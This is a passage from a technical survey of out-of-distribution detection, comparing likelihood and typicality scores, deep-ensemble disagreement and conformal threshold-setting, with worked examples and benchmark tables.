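Le Lan and Dinh question Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the supports are separate. They point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 would give every possible image a density above zero. But with so little noise, a perfect model in pixel coordinates would presumably still give house numbers an extremely low density. The argument shows that density cannot guarantee detection, but not that the true density of house numbers is high. For this pair of datasets, estimation error remains the more convincing explanation.

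The typical-set and estimation-error explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. As Zhang and colleagues note, Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 paper is about the model's typical set, and later authors applied the idea to the data. A flawed model can give images of house numbers a high density but almost no total probability, which puts them outside its typical set. Entropy explains how so little probability can produce such a high density.

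Researchers disagree about whether a better model would solve the problem. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised typicality test works well with existing models, and concludes that the failures of likelihood aren't clear evidence of a badly fitted model. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may work because they correct for estimation error, and that a good enough model wouldn't need the correction. Le Lan and Dinh expect the problem to remain unless someone states what the anomalies are like.

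Li and colleagues tested whether a better fit to the data improves detection. They trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihood on faces were poor detectors. As that likelihood rose, AUROC improved at first and then fell. Developers therefore can't rely on likelihood on their own data to choose a detector. This doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, since none of the flows was close to perfect.

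### Comparing two densities

A more direct objection to Bishop's plan is that it uses only half of the information it needs. If a share *π* of inputs is foreign and foreign inputs have density *q(x)*, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(foreign | *x*) = *π q(x)* / ( *π q(x)* + (1 − *π*) *p(x)* )

Suppose 1% of inputs are foreign and two inputs both have *p(x)* = 10⁻⁶. The first has a 1% probability of being foreign if its *q(x)* is also 10⁻⁶, while the second has a 91% probability if its *q(x)* is 10⁻³. Li and colleagues emphasise that *p(x)* alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

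Their example is a source that produces 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds makes dogs look far more foreign than cats. That doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals that are neither.

Likelihood-ratio methods train a second, "background" model to represent foreign data and score each input by log *p*_background(*x*) − log *p(x)*. The background model may learn from noisy versions of the training images, for example, so that it captures general image statistics but not the specific content. The ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop's method is itself a ratio with a uniform background, which leaves its assumption about foreign data implicit.

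The complexity correction uses an ordinary image compressor as the background. It subtracts the image's compressed file size, for example as a PNG, from the number of bits the generative model uses to encode the image. A plain grey image no longer looks normal merely because it is simple, since the compressor can also store it in very few bits.

Both methods depend on the choice of background. Zhang and colleagues point out that a likelihood ratio is the best possible test when the foreign distribution is correctly specified, but that any improvement in detecting one kind of foreign data makes another kind harder to detect.

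### Testing for typicality

Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test raises an alarm when a likelihood is too high as well as when it is too low. It works in three steps:

1. Average −log *p(x)* over the training images to estimate the model's entropy.
2. Average −log *p(x)* over a batch of new images and measure how far this is from the estimate, in either direction.
3. Raise an alarm if the difference is larger than in 99% of batches drawn at random from held-out images.

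With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary batches. With a Glow model trained on ImageNet, the test was weaker at detecting CIFAR-10 images, flagging 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25.

Relying on batches is a drawback for a detector that must judge one image at a time. A camera could group successive frames, but the third step assumes the images in a batch are independent, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. So the engineer would have to set the threshold on real sequences.

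Sometimes even large batches don't help, because no threshold on likelihood, one-sided or two-sided, can separate sources whose likelihoods are the same. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, because letters and clothing had almost the same likelihoods. The same thing happened with CIFAR-10 images and a Glow trained on CelebA. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about a fifth of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100.

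Li and colleagues object that the choice of what counts as typical is arbitrary. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the point with a 1 in every position is exactly √3072 from the centre, so its density is typical. But the average of its values is 1, which is about 55 standard deviations from the expected average of 0. The standard deviation of the average across samples is only 0.018. The point at the centre has a typical average but an unusually high density.

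### How the repairs compare

Kim and Yoon compared several repairs on single images, using a flow called ResFlow. Each heading in the table lists the training set first and the foreign dataset second, and the numbers are AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CelebA / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | Clothing / digits | House numbers / CIFAR-10 | Digits / clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
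| Likelihood | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Typicality | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Similarity-scaled noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three repairs all improve detection for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but each makes it worse for some other pair of datasets. With a model trained on digits, plain likelihood detects clothing well, but the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both ruin that detection. Typicality takes the result on CelebA faces from weak to worse than guessing, most likely because the faces' likelihoods cluster near the CIFAR-10 average.

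Plain likelihood reaches 0.88 on clothing and digits, the pair on which Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model gave the foreign images higher likelihoods. Kim and Yoon used a different flow, enlarged the images slightly and copied the grey channel into three. The reversal evidently depends on these choices as well as on the datasets.

The last two rows show Kim and Yoon's own method, which follows from their experiment with noisy images of house numbers. A pretrained ResNet-152 measures how similar a new image is to the most similar training image. The program then adds noise to the new image, adding more if the similarity is lower, and uses the flow to compute the noisy image's likelihood. Foreign images tend to receive more noise, so their likelihood falls.

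The method works on all six pairs, but the flow seems to contribute little. On nine of the ten pairs Kim and Yoon tested, the similarity alone, which is a nearest-neighbour score, did at least as well as the full method. Detection still worked when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. In a separate test, they replaced the similarities with random values that separated the two groups less well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Adding the flow raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82, but they ran this test only with a flow trained on house numbers, where plain likelihood already works almost perfectly.

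Another repair, proposed by Kamkari and colleagues in 2024, combines likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's data can vary near an input. A high-density region with few such directions can contain very little probability, as in the example of the thin Gaussian, so a detector can require both a high likelihood and a high local dimension before treating an input as familiar. This targets foreign images that are simpler than the training data. It helps less with equally complex foreign images that also have a high likelihood.

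### Diffusion models and newer flows

Better image generators don't necessarily solve the problem. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their error in removing it, the diffusion loss, gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. Li and colleagues used the diffusion loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet to detect out-of-distribution images. This worked fairly well for photographs of plants and animals but failed badly for photographs of textures. The model could often remove noise from the textures accurately even though it had never trained on that dataset, so their loss was low.

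Other diffusion scores use more than the loss. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that examines the model's output at several noise levels and another that turns an image into noise and back, then analyses the reconstruction.

Cao and colleagues used a speech-generation model, a continuous normalising flow, to detect mispronounced speech sounds. Such a flow moves a sample gradually from noise to data, and a neural network gives the velocity at each point along the way. They found that the model also gave high likelihoods to foreign samples. One difficulty is that a single wrong sound is a small part of a recording, so its effect disappears in a likelihood computed over the whole.

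They therefore followed only the part of the flow that corresponds to one sound, while still giving the model the rest of the recording as context. They replaced likelihood with measures of the shape of that part's path, calculated from the velocities, and these detected real mispronunciations better than likelihood-based scores. As with Kim and Yoon's similarity measure, the improvement came from a signal other than likelihood.

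### Densities fitted to features

Fitting the density to a network's features instead of pixels avoids some of the problems caused by pixel correlations. The Mahalanobis score does this with what amounts to a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, and Keser and colleagues did it by fitting a flow to an encoder's features.

A better density model of a classifier's features can still be a worse detector. Li and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis mixture to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. At every step, the likelihood of held-out ImageNet features fell and the AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD rose.

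A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar inputs perfectly, but its AUROC is 0.86 because it treats large negative values as foreign when they are almost certainly familiar. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes the fit terrible but raises AUROC to 0.92, because the model now treats inputs as more foreign the further right they lie. Choosing this model requires knowing that the foreign inputs lie to the right.

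The ImageNet result may not hold for other networks. With the identity matrix as the covariance, the Mahalanobis score becomes ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, which did worse than the full Mahalanobis distance on far data in the *ReMaD* tests. We can't tell from the likelihood of the familiar features which of the two distances will detect unfamiliar data better.

### Where a likelihood boundary still works

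For images, a low-likelihood alarm is best at catching inputs more complex than the training data. Random noise takes more than four times as many bits to encode as a CIFAR-10 image, so severe sensor noise should be easy to detect. In Kim and Yoon's table, a flow trained on house numbers also separates them almost perfectly from CIFAR-10 images using likelihood alone.

The alarm also needs an upper limit on the likelihood to catch simplified images, such as those from a covered lens or a frozen grey frame, which would have a far higher likelihood than any normal image. Fog is harder to catch. It lowers contrast and moves pixels towards grey, which raised likelihood in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment. Light fog could therefore leave the likelihood within the normal range, even if it makes a runway harder to recognise.

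An engineer can check for this with the imitated shifts described in the previous section. If fog or blur raises the likelihood, an alarm for low likelihood will miss that shift. If some of the altered images have likelihoods near the training average, even a two-sided alarm will miss those images.

Likelihood is more reliable when the input is a short list of measurements. A 2026 paper by Kim, Phee and Yoon tries to explain why the reversal rarely appears in tabular data. The choice of coordinates still matters, but it is much easier to justify measuring altitude in feet or on a logarithmic scale than to justify the way a camera encodes its pixels.

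## Score an input by disagreement among several models

A disagreement score flags inputs on which several models trained for the same task give different answers. The models usually form a deep ensemble, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared it with other methods on shifted data and found that it generally held up best. It works as follows:

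1. Train *M* copies of one network on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order.
2. Run the new input *x* through every copy. Member *m* returns a probability for each class, *p_m(y|x)*.
3. Average these probabilities to get *p̄(y|x)*, which also serves as the ensemble's answer.
4. Measure how far the members are from one another, and raise an alarm above a threshold.

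When the models predict a quantity, such as a molecule's energy, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance of their predictions.

### Splitting the entropy

For classifiers, the usual measure comes from entropy, *H(p)* = −Σ *p(y)* log₂ *p(y)*. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

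*H(p̄)* = (1/*M*) Σ *H(p_m)* + (1/*M*) Σ KL(*p_m*‖*p̄*)

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is 0 only when all members give the same probabilities.

For example, two models might each classify a photograph as a cat or a dog. If a model gives one class a probability of 95%, its prediction has an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits.

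| Case | Model 1 (cat / dog) | Model 2 (cat / dog) | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both uncertain | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Confident of different answers | 95% / 5% | 5% / 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Confident of the same answer | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50% for each class in the first two cases, so only the split distinguishes them. A blurred photograph of a familiar animal might produce the first case, and an unfamiliar animal the second. The third can come from an easy photograph or from a mistake that both models share.

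Researchers often call the average entropy "aleatoric" (due to randomness in the data) and the mutual information "epistemic" (due to lack of knowledge). These labels are only approximate because the average entropy also includes any ignorance that all the members share, as *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out.

### Why disagreement should rise away from the data

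Training pushes the models towards the same answers on the training data but does little to constrain their answers on other inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) works this out exactly for linear models with more weights than training examples.

Suppose each model in an ensemble predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, starting from random weights with standard deviation *α*. In every training example, *x*₂ is 0 and the correct answer is 2*x*₁. Training moves *w*₁ to 2 in every model but never changes *w*₂, because *w*₂ has no effect on the training error. At (1, 0), all the models predict 2. At (1, 3), they predict 2 + 3*w*₂, so their predictions have a standard deviation of 3*α*.

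At (5, 0), however, every member predicts 10, even if no training example had *x*₁ above 1. If the true relationship bends beyond *x*₁ = 1, they are all wrong by the same amount. Disagreement grows only in directions that the training data leave undetermined, so the members can agree on an input that is far from the data.

The size of the disagreement also depends on *α*, a training setting. Doubling *α* doubles the spread at (1, 3), even though the members are trained on the same data. Young confirmed the general formula using ensembles of 256 linear models, with a median error of 1.9%. An engineer therefore can't treat a disagreement score as an absolute measure of ignorance, or reuse a threshold from an ensemble trained with other settings.

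Real networks aren't linear, but their disagreement often rises on unfamiliar data too. In one family of language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, the models disagreed more on chess games, chemical formulas, music notation and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text.

### When the members are wrong together

Members of an ensemble share their architecture and training data, so they can all learn the same shortcut. If every training photograph of a boat contains water, ten networks may all learn to look for water and miss a boat on a trailer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

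Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate the error that disagreement exposes from the error it misses. If *L̄* is the average loss of a member, *L*_ens the loss of the pooled prediction and *E* the loss of a perfect predictor, then

*L̄* − *E* = (*L̄* − *L*_ens) + (*L*_ens − *E*)

The first bracket is the error that pooling removes, and it is zero if the members always agree. The second is the error that remains after pooling, including mistakes the members share. Across several families of language models, the first bracket fell by roughly 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in model size. The second fell faster, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the error as the total shrank. The size of that share depends on *E*, which nobody can observe directly.

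Agreement can also mean that the members have all learned to give the same uncertain prediction. In simulations by Young, each task had two regions of inputs, and a hidden coin flip set the probability of label 1 in the second region to either 90% or 10%. Each task's examples came only from the first region and revealed nothing about the coin. Networks trained across many such tasks learn that the best prediction in the second region is 50%. In ensembles of eight, disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell from 0.231 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) early in training to 0.00035, while the true lack of knowledge stayed at 0.368. A network trained once on a single dataset is closer to the linear case, so this collapse is mainly a concern for models that learn from many simulated datasets.

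### Does more data make detection worse?

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that the range of plausible parameters narrows as a model sees more in-distribution data, and shrinks to a point with unlimited data. There would then be no uncertainty about the parameters, even though the model could still receive out-of-distribution inputs.

They tested this with a linear layer that sorted aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They replaced the ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the fitted weights to represent how uncertain those weights are. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single fixed set of weights.

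That layer has only about 1,500 weights, and ordinary data can determine them. The members of a full ensemble also differ in the layers that compute the features. In the linear example above, a million more training examples with *x*₂ = 0 would leave *w*₂ as random as before, and Young proves that in-distribution data can never remove this kind of uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, in small language models, extra data hardly changed disagreement after an initial phase. The experiment by Li and colleagues therefore doesn't show that deep ensembles get worse with more data.

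Their conceptual point is harder to dismiss, because the models disagree about which label is right, not about where the input came from. The usual reply is that users care about the label. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the loss a learner could expect to avoid by being told the true probabilities of the answers. By that definition, if enough data have settled how to read a road sign, the models should agree on the same sign in thin fog, and an alarm would be a nuisance.

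This is a good reply for covariate shift if the members agree because the data determined the answer. It fails for an input from a new class, because any label the members could agree on is wrong.

### Results on ImageNet

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles with many alternatives in the benchmark of *probly*, a software package. They used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with ten members per ensemble and three runs. Each foreign column below averages the AUROC over two datasets. In selective prediction, the model declines its most uncertain inputs, and the column for this task averages accuracy on the remaining inputs over all possible rejection rates.

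| Method | Near foreign data | Far foreign data | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.930 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.916 |
| Dropout at test time | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.921 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.751 | 0.761 | 0.912 |
| Separate heads on one network | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.902 |

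The ensemble clearly beats a single network on far data but only barely on near data. It has the best selective prediction result in the benchmark, but it leads the single network by less than one percentage point.

The credal score uses the same ten networks. For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities given by any network set the limits. The score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among all possible predictions within those limits. On near data, switching to this score helped more than going from one network to ten had.

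The benchmark may underestimate ensembles, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from scratch, the ensemble raised AUROC on near out-of-distribution data from 0.872 to 0.901.

Still, ten networks are not obviously better than one network with a good distance score. In the tests by Yahiaoui and colleagues described earlier, two such scores on a single ResNet-50 reached 0.90 and 0.95 on far data. The comparison is rough because the networks and foreign datasets differed, but the gap is large.

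### Matching the measure to the task

Hofman and colleagues (2025) compared several measures on the same ensembles of ResNet-18 networks, which were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on three foreign datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, AUROC was 0.860 for mutual information, 0.852 for the average squared difference from the mean prediction, and 0.762 for a measure that counts only disagreement about the top class. These three measures ranked in the same order on the other two datasets.

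The third measure leaves out how confident each model is. If one model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%, both choose "cat" and the measure is 0, while mutual information is 0.09 bits. The third measure worked best in active learning, where the aim is to choose which examples people should label next.

Hofman and colleagues prove that in selective prediction, a model should decline the inputs with the highest expected loss, so the score to use is total uncertainty. In the first case of the cat-and-dog table, mutual information is 0, but the answer will be wrong half the time. An operator who wants to catch both foreign and ambiguous inputs can compute mutual information and total uncertainty from the same predictions. They caution that the ranking for foreign data may depend on the type of shift.

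### How many members, and at what cost

A small ensemble underestimates disagreement. If the members are independent draws from the same training procedure, their expected variance around their average is (*M* − 1)/*M* of the variance across all models that procedure could produce. That is 50% with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. More members also make the score for each input less noisy. Five members is a reasonable start. The threshold needs resetting whenever *M* changes.

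Training time rises almost in proportion to the number of models. In the *probly* benchmark, a single ImageNet network took about 3 hours to train and an ensemble took about 25. The operator must also store every model and run each one on every input. Running them in parallel is faster but takes the same amount of computation.

Each member of the ensemble must be a single network, not an average of several, because averaging reduces the disagreement being measured. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that disagreement between random forests, which average many decision trees, vanishes as trees are added to each forest.

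Most cheaper substitutes save work by sharing weights, which also removes disagreement:

- **Late branching** trains one network and splits it into several partway through. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between independent language models. Training only small add-on matrices (LoRA) from a late checkpoint cuts what remains by another factor of two to four.
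- **BatchEnsemble** gives each member its own scaling of one shared set of weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested four members on handwritten digits and found almost no disagreement between them, even on foreign data.
- **Separate heads** share everything except the final layer. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) explains that heads with the same features, labels and objective tend to learn the same function. On CIFAR-10 in the *probly* benchmark, their AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.
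- **Dropout at test time** switches off random parts of one network on each of many runs. It needs no extra networks, but the benchmark used 100 runs per input and gained almost nothing over one.

The Laplace approximation is the exception in the ImageNet table. It used only one trained network and matched the ensemble on foreign data, but it was worse than the plain network at selective prediction.

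When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded ensemble members for disagreeing during training, the members disagreed more but also became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit. Fine-tuning models to disagree on a batch of new inputs is a separate technique for detecting harmful shifts.

### Checking for shared error

The first check, which needs no labels, is to count how often each pair of members chooses different classes on held-out data and on the imitated shifts used earlier to choose features. If the rate stays near zero while a shift visibly degrades the images, either the members are robust to the shift or they are making the same mistakes.

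Labeling some of the shifted images shows whether the ensemble members make the same errors. Suppose two members each misclassify 20% of foggy images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the images. If both are wrong on 15%, they share three-quarters of their errors, and whenever they choose the same wrong class with similar confidence, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, will be close to zero. The error rate on images where all the members agree shows how much a disagreement score can miss.

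When that rate is too high, adding more copies of the same network is unlikely to help. A member with a different architecture, or one pretrained on other data, is more likely to make different mistakes. It may also disagree with the others on ordinary inputs because it is less accurate, so its effect on false alarms needs checking too. A distance score on one member's features takes less compute and can catch some of the unfamiliar inputs on which every member agrees.

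## Set the alarm threshold with conformal methods

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Developers of distance detectors usually experiment to find the value that best separates in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones, but Luengo and Herrera point out that such thresholds have no theoretical backing. Conformal methods set the threshold using only held-out in-distribution inputs, and they limit the false-alarm rate for any score. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that set off the alarm.

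### From score to p-value

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard procedure. If higher scores mean more foreign, it works as follows:

1. Hold out *n* in-distribution inputs that played no part in training the model or fitting the score. These are the calibration set.
2. Compute their scores, *s*₁ to *sₙ*.
3. For a new input *x*, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as *s(x)*, and compute *p(x)* = (1 + count) / (*n* + 1).
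4. Raise an alarm if *p(x)* ≤ *α*, where *α* is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept.

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. If the new input is an ordinary one, shuffling it among the calibration inputs must not change their joint probability. When we rank all *n* + 1 scores from the highest down, the new score is then equally likely to take any place *R*. Without ties, *p(x)* = *R*/(*n* + 1), so

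*P*( *p(x)* ≤ *α* ) = *P*( *R* ≤ *α*(*n* + 1) ) = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋ / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ties can only raise *p(x)*, which makes false alarms rarer. Nothing in the argument depends on the score's formula or the shape of the data.

If engineers calibrated a nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 on the stored training images, each image would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0. The threshold would then be 0, and practically every new image would set off the alarm.

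### One calibration set can be unlucky

With *n* = 999 and *α* = 0.05, *α*(*n* + 1) is 50, so the threshold *τ* is the 50th highest calibration score. The detector raises an alarm when the new score is higher than *τ*.

The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but the engineer draws only one and keeps using it. For continuous scores, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. It falls between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With only 99 calibration inputs, that range widens to 1.7% to 10%.

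The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(*nα*), so a 1% alarm needs five times as many calibration inputs as a 5% alarm for the same relative precision. An engineer who wants more certainty can raise the threshold. With 999 calibration inputs, setting it at the 41st highest score instead of the 50th keeps the realised rate at or below 5% with just over 90% probability. Bates and colleagues also derive limits that hold for every threshold at once, so an engineer can choose *α* after looking at the calibration scores.

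### Prediction sets give a different guarantee

The best-known use of conformal methods is the prediction set, a list of possible answers that should include the true one. For a classifier, engineers score each labelled calibration example as 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true class, then use the same ranking argument to set a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the list contains every class with a probability of at least 20%, so a photograph rated 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% fox gets the list "cat, dog". With *α* = 0.05, the true class is missing from at most 5% of lists on average.

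This guarantee covers inputs together with their answers, and it fails when the inputs shift. In fog, the model may give the true class a low probability more often, so that more than 5% of lists omit it. If an input comes from a new class, its list always omits the true class. The outlier test keeps its guarantee when foreign inputs arrive because that guarantee only limits alarms on ordinary inputs.

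Prediction sets are also unreliable as alarms. A model that is 99% sure a dog is a cat returns a set containing only "cat", which looks like a confident answer about a familiar input.

The outlier test accepts inputs within a data-defined envelope that contains, on average, at least 95% of ordinary inputs. Christensen and colleagues calibrate their kernel boundary this way, setting *α* to a documented "false-exclusion budget".

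### When the mix of inputs changes

The false-alarm rate can drift even when no new kind of input appears. Suppose 80% of calibration images were taken during the day and 20% at night, and the detector flags 3% of ordinary day images and 13% of ordinary night images. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If the mix shifts to half day and half night in winter, the rate rises to 8%.

Weighting can correct this. Each calibration image gets a weight *w*, its kind's share in service divided by its kind's share in the calibration set. Here that is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night. The weighted p-value is

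*p_w(x)* = ( *w(x)* + sum of *wᵢ* where *sᵢ* ≥ *s(x)* ) / ( *w(x)* + sum of all *wᵢ* )

With correct weights, the false-alarm rate is again at most *α* on average. The same weights also restore the coverage guarantee for prediction sets, provided the right answer for a given input hasn't changed.

This correction makes the threshold less precise. By a common rule of thumb, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², 1,000 weighted calibration images with 200 from night give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. If only 10 were from night, they would give about as much as 40.

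Weighting can't help outside the support of the calibration data. If no calibration image contains fog, the weight of a foggy image is a positive number divided by zero. As *w(x)* grows without limit, *p_w(x)* approaches 1, so the outlier test never raises an alarm, and a weighted prediction set would list every class. Both results satisfy the guarantee but are useless. Estimating the weights from recent service data carries a similar risk, because any foreign inputs in those data then count as normal.

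### Most alarms can be false

In the earlier AUROC example, 1% of inputs were foreign and about one alarm in nine was real. If only 1 input in 1,000 is foreign, the share of real alarms is far smaller, even for a detector that catches 90% of foreign inputs and flags only 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 foreign ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are real.

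For half the alarms to be real, *α* would have to fall to about 0.09% while the detector still caught 90% of foreign inputs. It would usually catch fewer, because lowering *α* raises the threshold. The calibration set would also have to grow, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). With fewer than about 1,100 calibration inputs, the detector could never raise an alarm at that *α*. Matching the relative precision of the earlier example would take about 55,000 inputs.

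### Testing many inputs at once

Operators who review inputs in batches may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, than about the share of ordinary inputs flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate by sorting the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kα*/*m*, and flagging the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values.

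For example, an operator testing 1,000 inputs might accept a false discovery rate of 10%. The procedure flags 20 inputs if the 20th smallest p-value is at most 0.002. If all 1,000 inputs were ordinary, about two p-values would be that small, so about two of the 20 alarms are probably false.

Conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set share its errors. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds, at least on average over calibration sets, but that Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values into one test of a whole batch, is no longer valid. With three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs, a nominal 5% Fisher test raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time.

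They also offer stricter p-values, which are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, rather than only on average. They compared the two kinds of p-values on seven datasets, with 10% outliers in every test set and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The scores came from an isolation forest, which rates a point as unusual if a few random splits can separate it from the rest. The third column gives the false discovery rate that one in ten simulated users exceeded.

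| Dataset | Average false discovery rate | Exceeded by one user in ten | Outliers caught | Outliers caught, stricter p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 20% | 23% | 98% | 98% |
| KDDCup99 | 19% | 23% | 75% | 68% |
| Credit card | 19% | 23% | 68% | 61% |
| Digits | 20% | 27% | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 19% | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Cover | 10% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| ALOI | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The average false discovery rate met the target on every dataset, within sampling error. The share of outliers caught ranged from zero to 98%, depending on how well the score separates outliers from ordinary data. The stricter p-values lowered the third column to about 20% or less on every dataset, but they also cut the number of outliers caught on the digits by more than three quarters.

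The procedure works poorly when foreign inputs are very rare. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value can be below 0.001, so in the example with 1,000 new inputs the procedure either flags none or flags at least ten. To flag a single foreign input among 1,000 ordinary-looking ones, it would need at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

### Betting against a stream

Testing every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second would produce 90 false alarms a minute at *α* = 0.05. It makes more sense to pool evidence over time and raise an alarm only when small p-values persist.

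Conformal test martingales detect change by betting against the assumption that nothing has changed, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes. Under that assumption, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The betting starts with a capital of 1, and each p-value *p* multiplies the capital by a factor such as 0.5/√*p*, which averages exactly 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it.

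*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces the guarantee to Ville's inequality of 1939. In a fair game of this kind, the probability that the capital ever reaches *C* is at most 1/*C*. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however long the stream. Two p-values of 0.01 at the start would bring the capital to 25 and set off the alarm.

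The game is fair only if the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. To meet these conditions, the standard version adds each new input to the comparison set after it is tested and breaks ties at random. With a fixed calibration set, an unlucky sample makes every p-value slightly too small, and the error compounds over a long stream. *Betting on Moments* (2026) adds that the gambler may look only at the p-values, because no worthwhile bet stays fair if the gambler also sees the data.

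The simple version is slow to raise an alarm after a long run of ordinary inputs. With the factor 0.5/√*p*, the logarithm of the capital falls by an average of 0.19 per ordinary input, so after 100 inputs the capital is typically about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Reaching 20 would then take 14 p-values of 0.01 in a row, instead of the two needed at the start. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews procedures that avoid this. One of them, a conformal version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, in effect compares the capital with its lowest earlier value. It limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance of ever having one.

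### Video frames are not exchangeable

Nearly identical neighbouring frames are a problem for martingales, as they are for the typicality test, because odd frames usually come in runs. If ten frames in a row show the same slightly unusual scene, each with a p-value of 0.05, the factor 0.5/√*p* multiplies the capital by about 2.24 each time, or 3,125 in total. The capital grows as if one mildly unusual scene, of a kind that makes up 5% of ordinary driving, were ten independent pieces of evidence.

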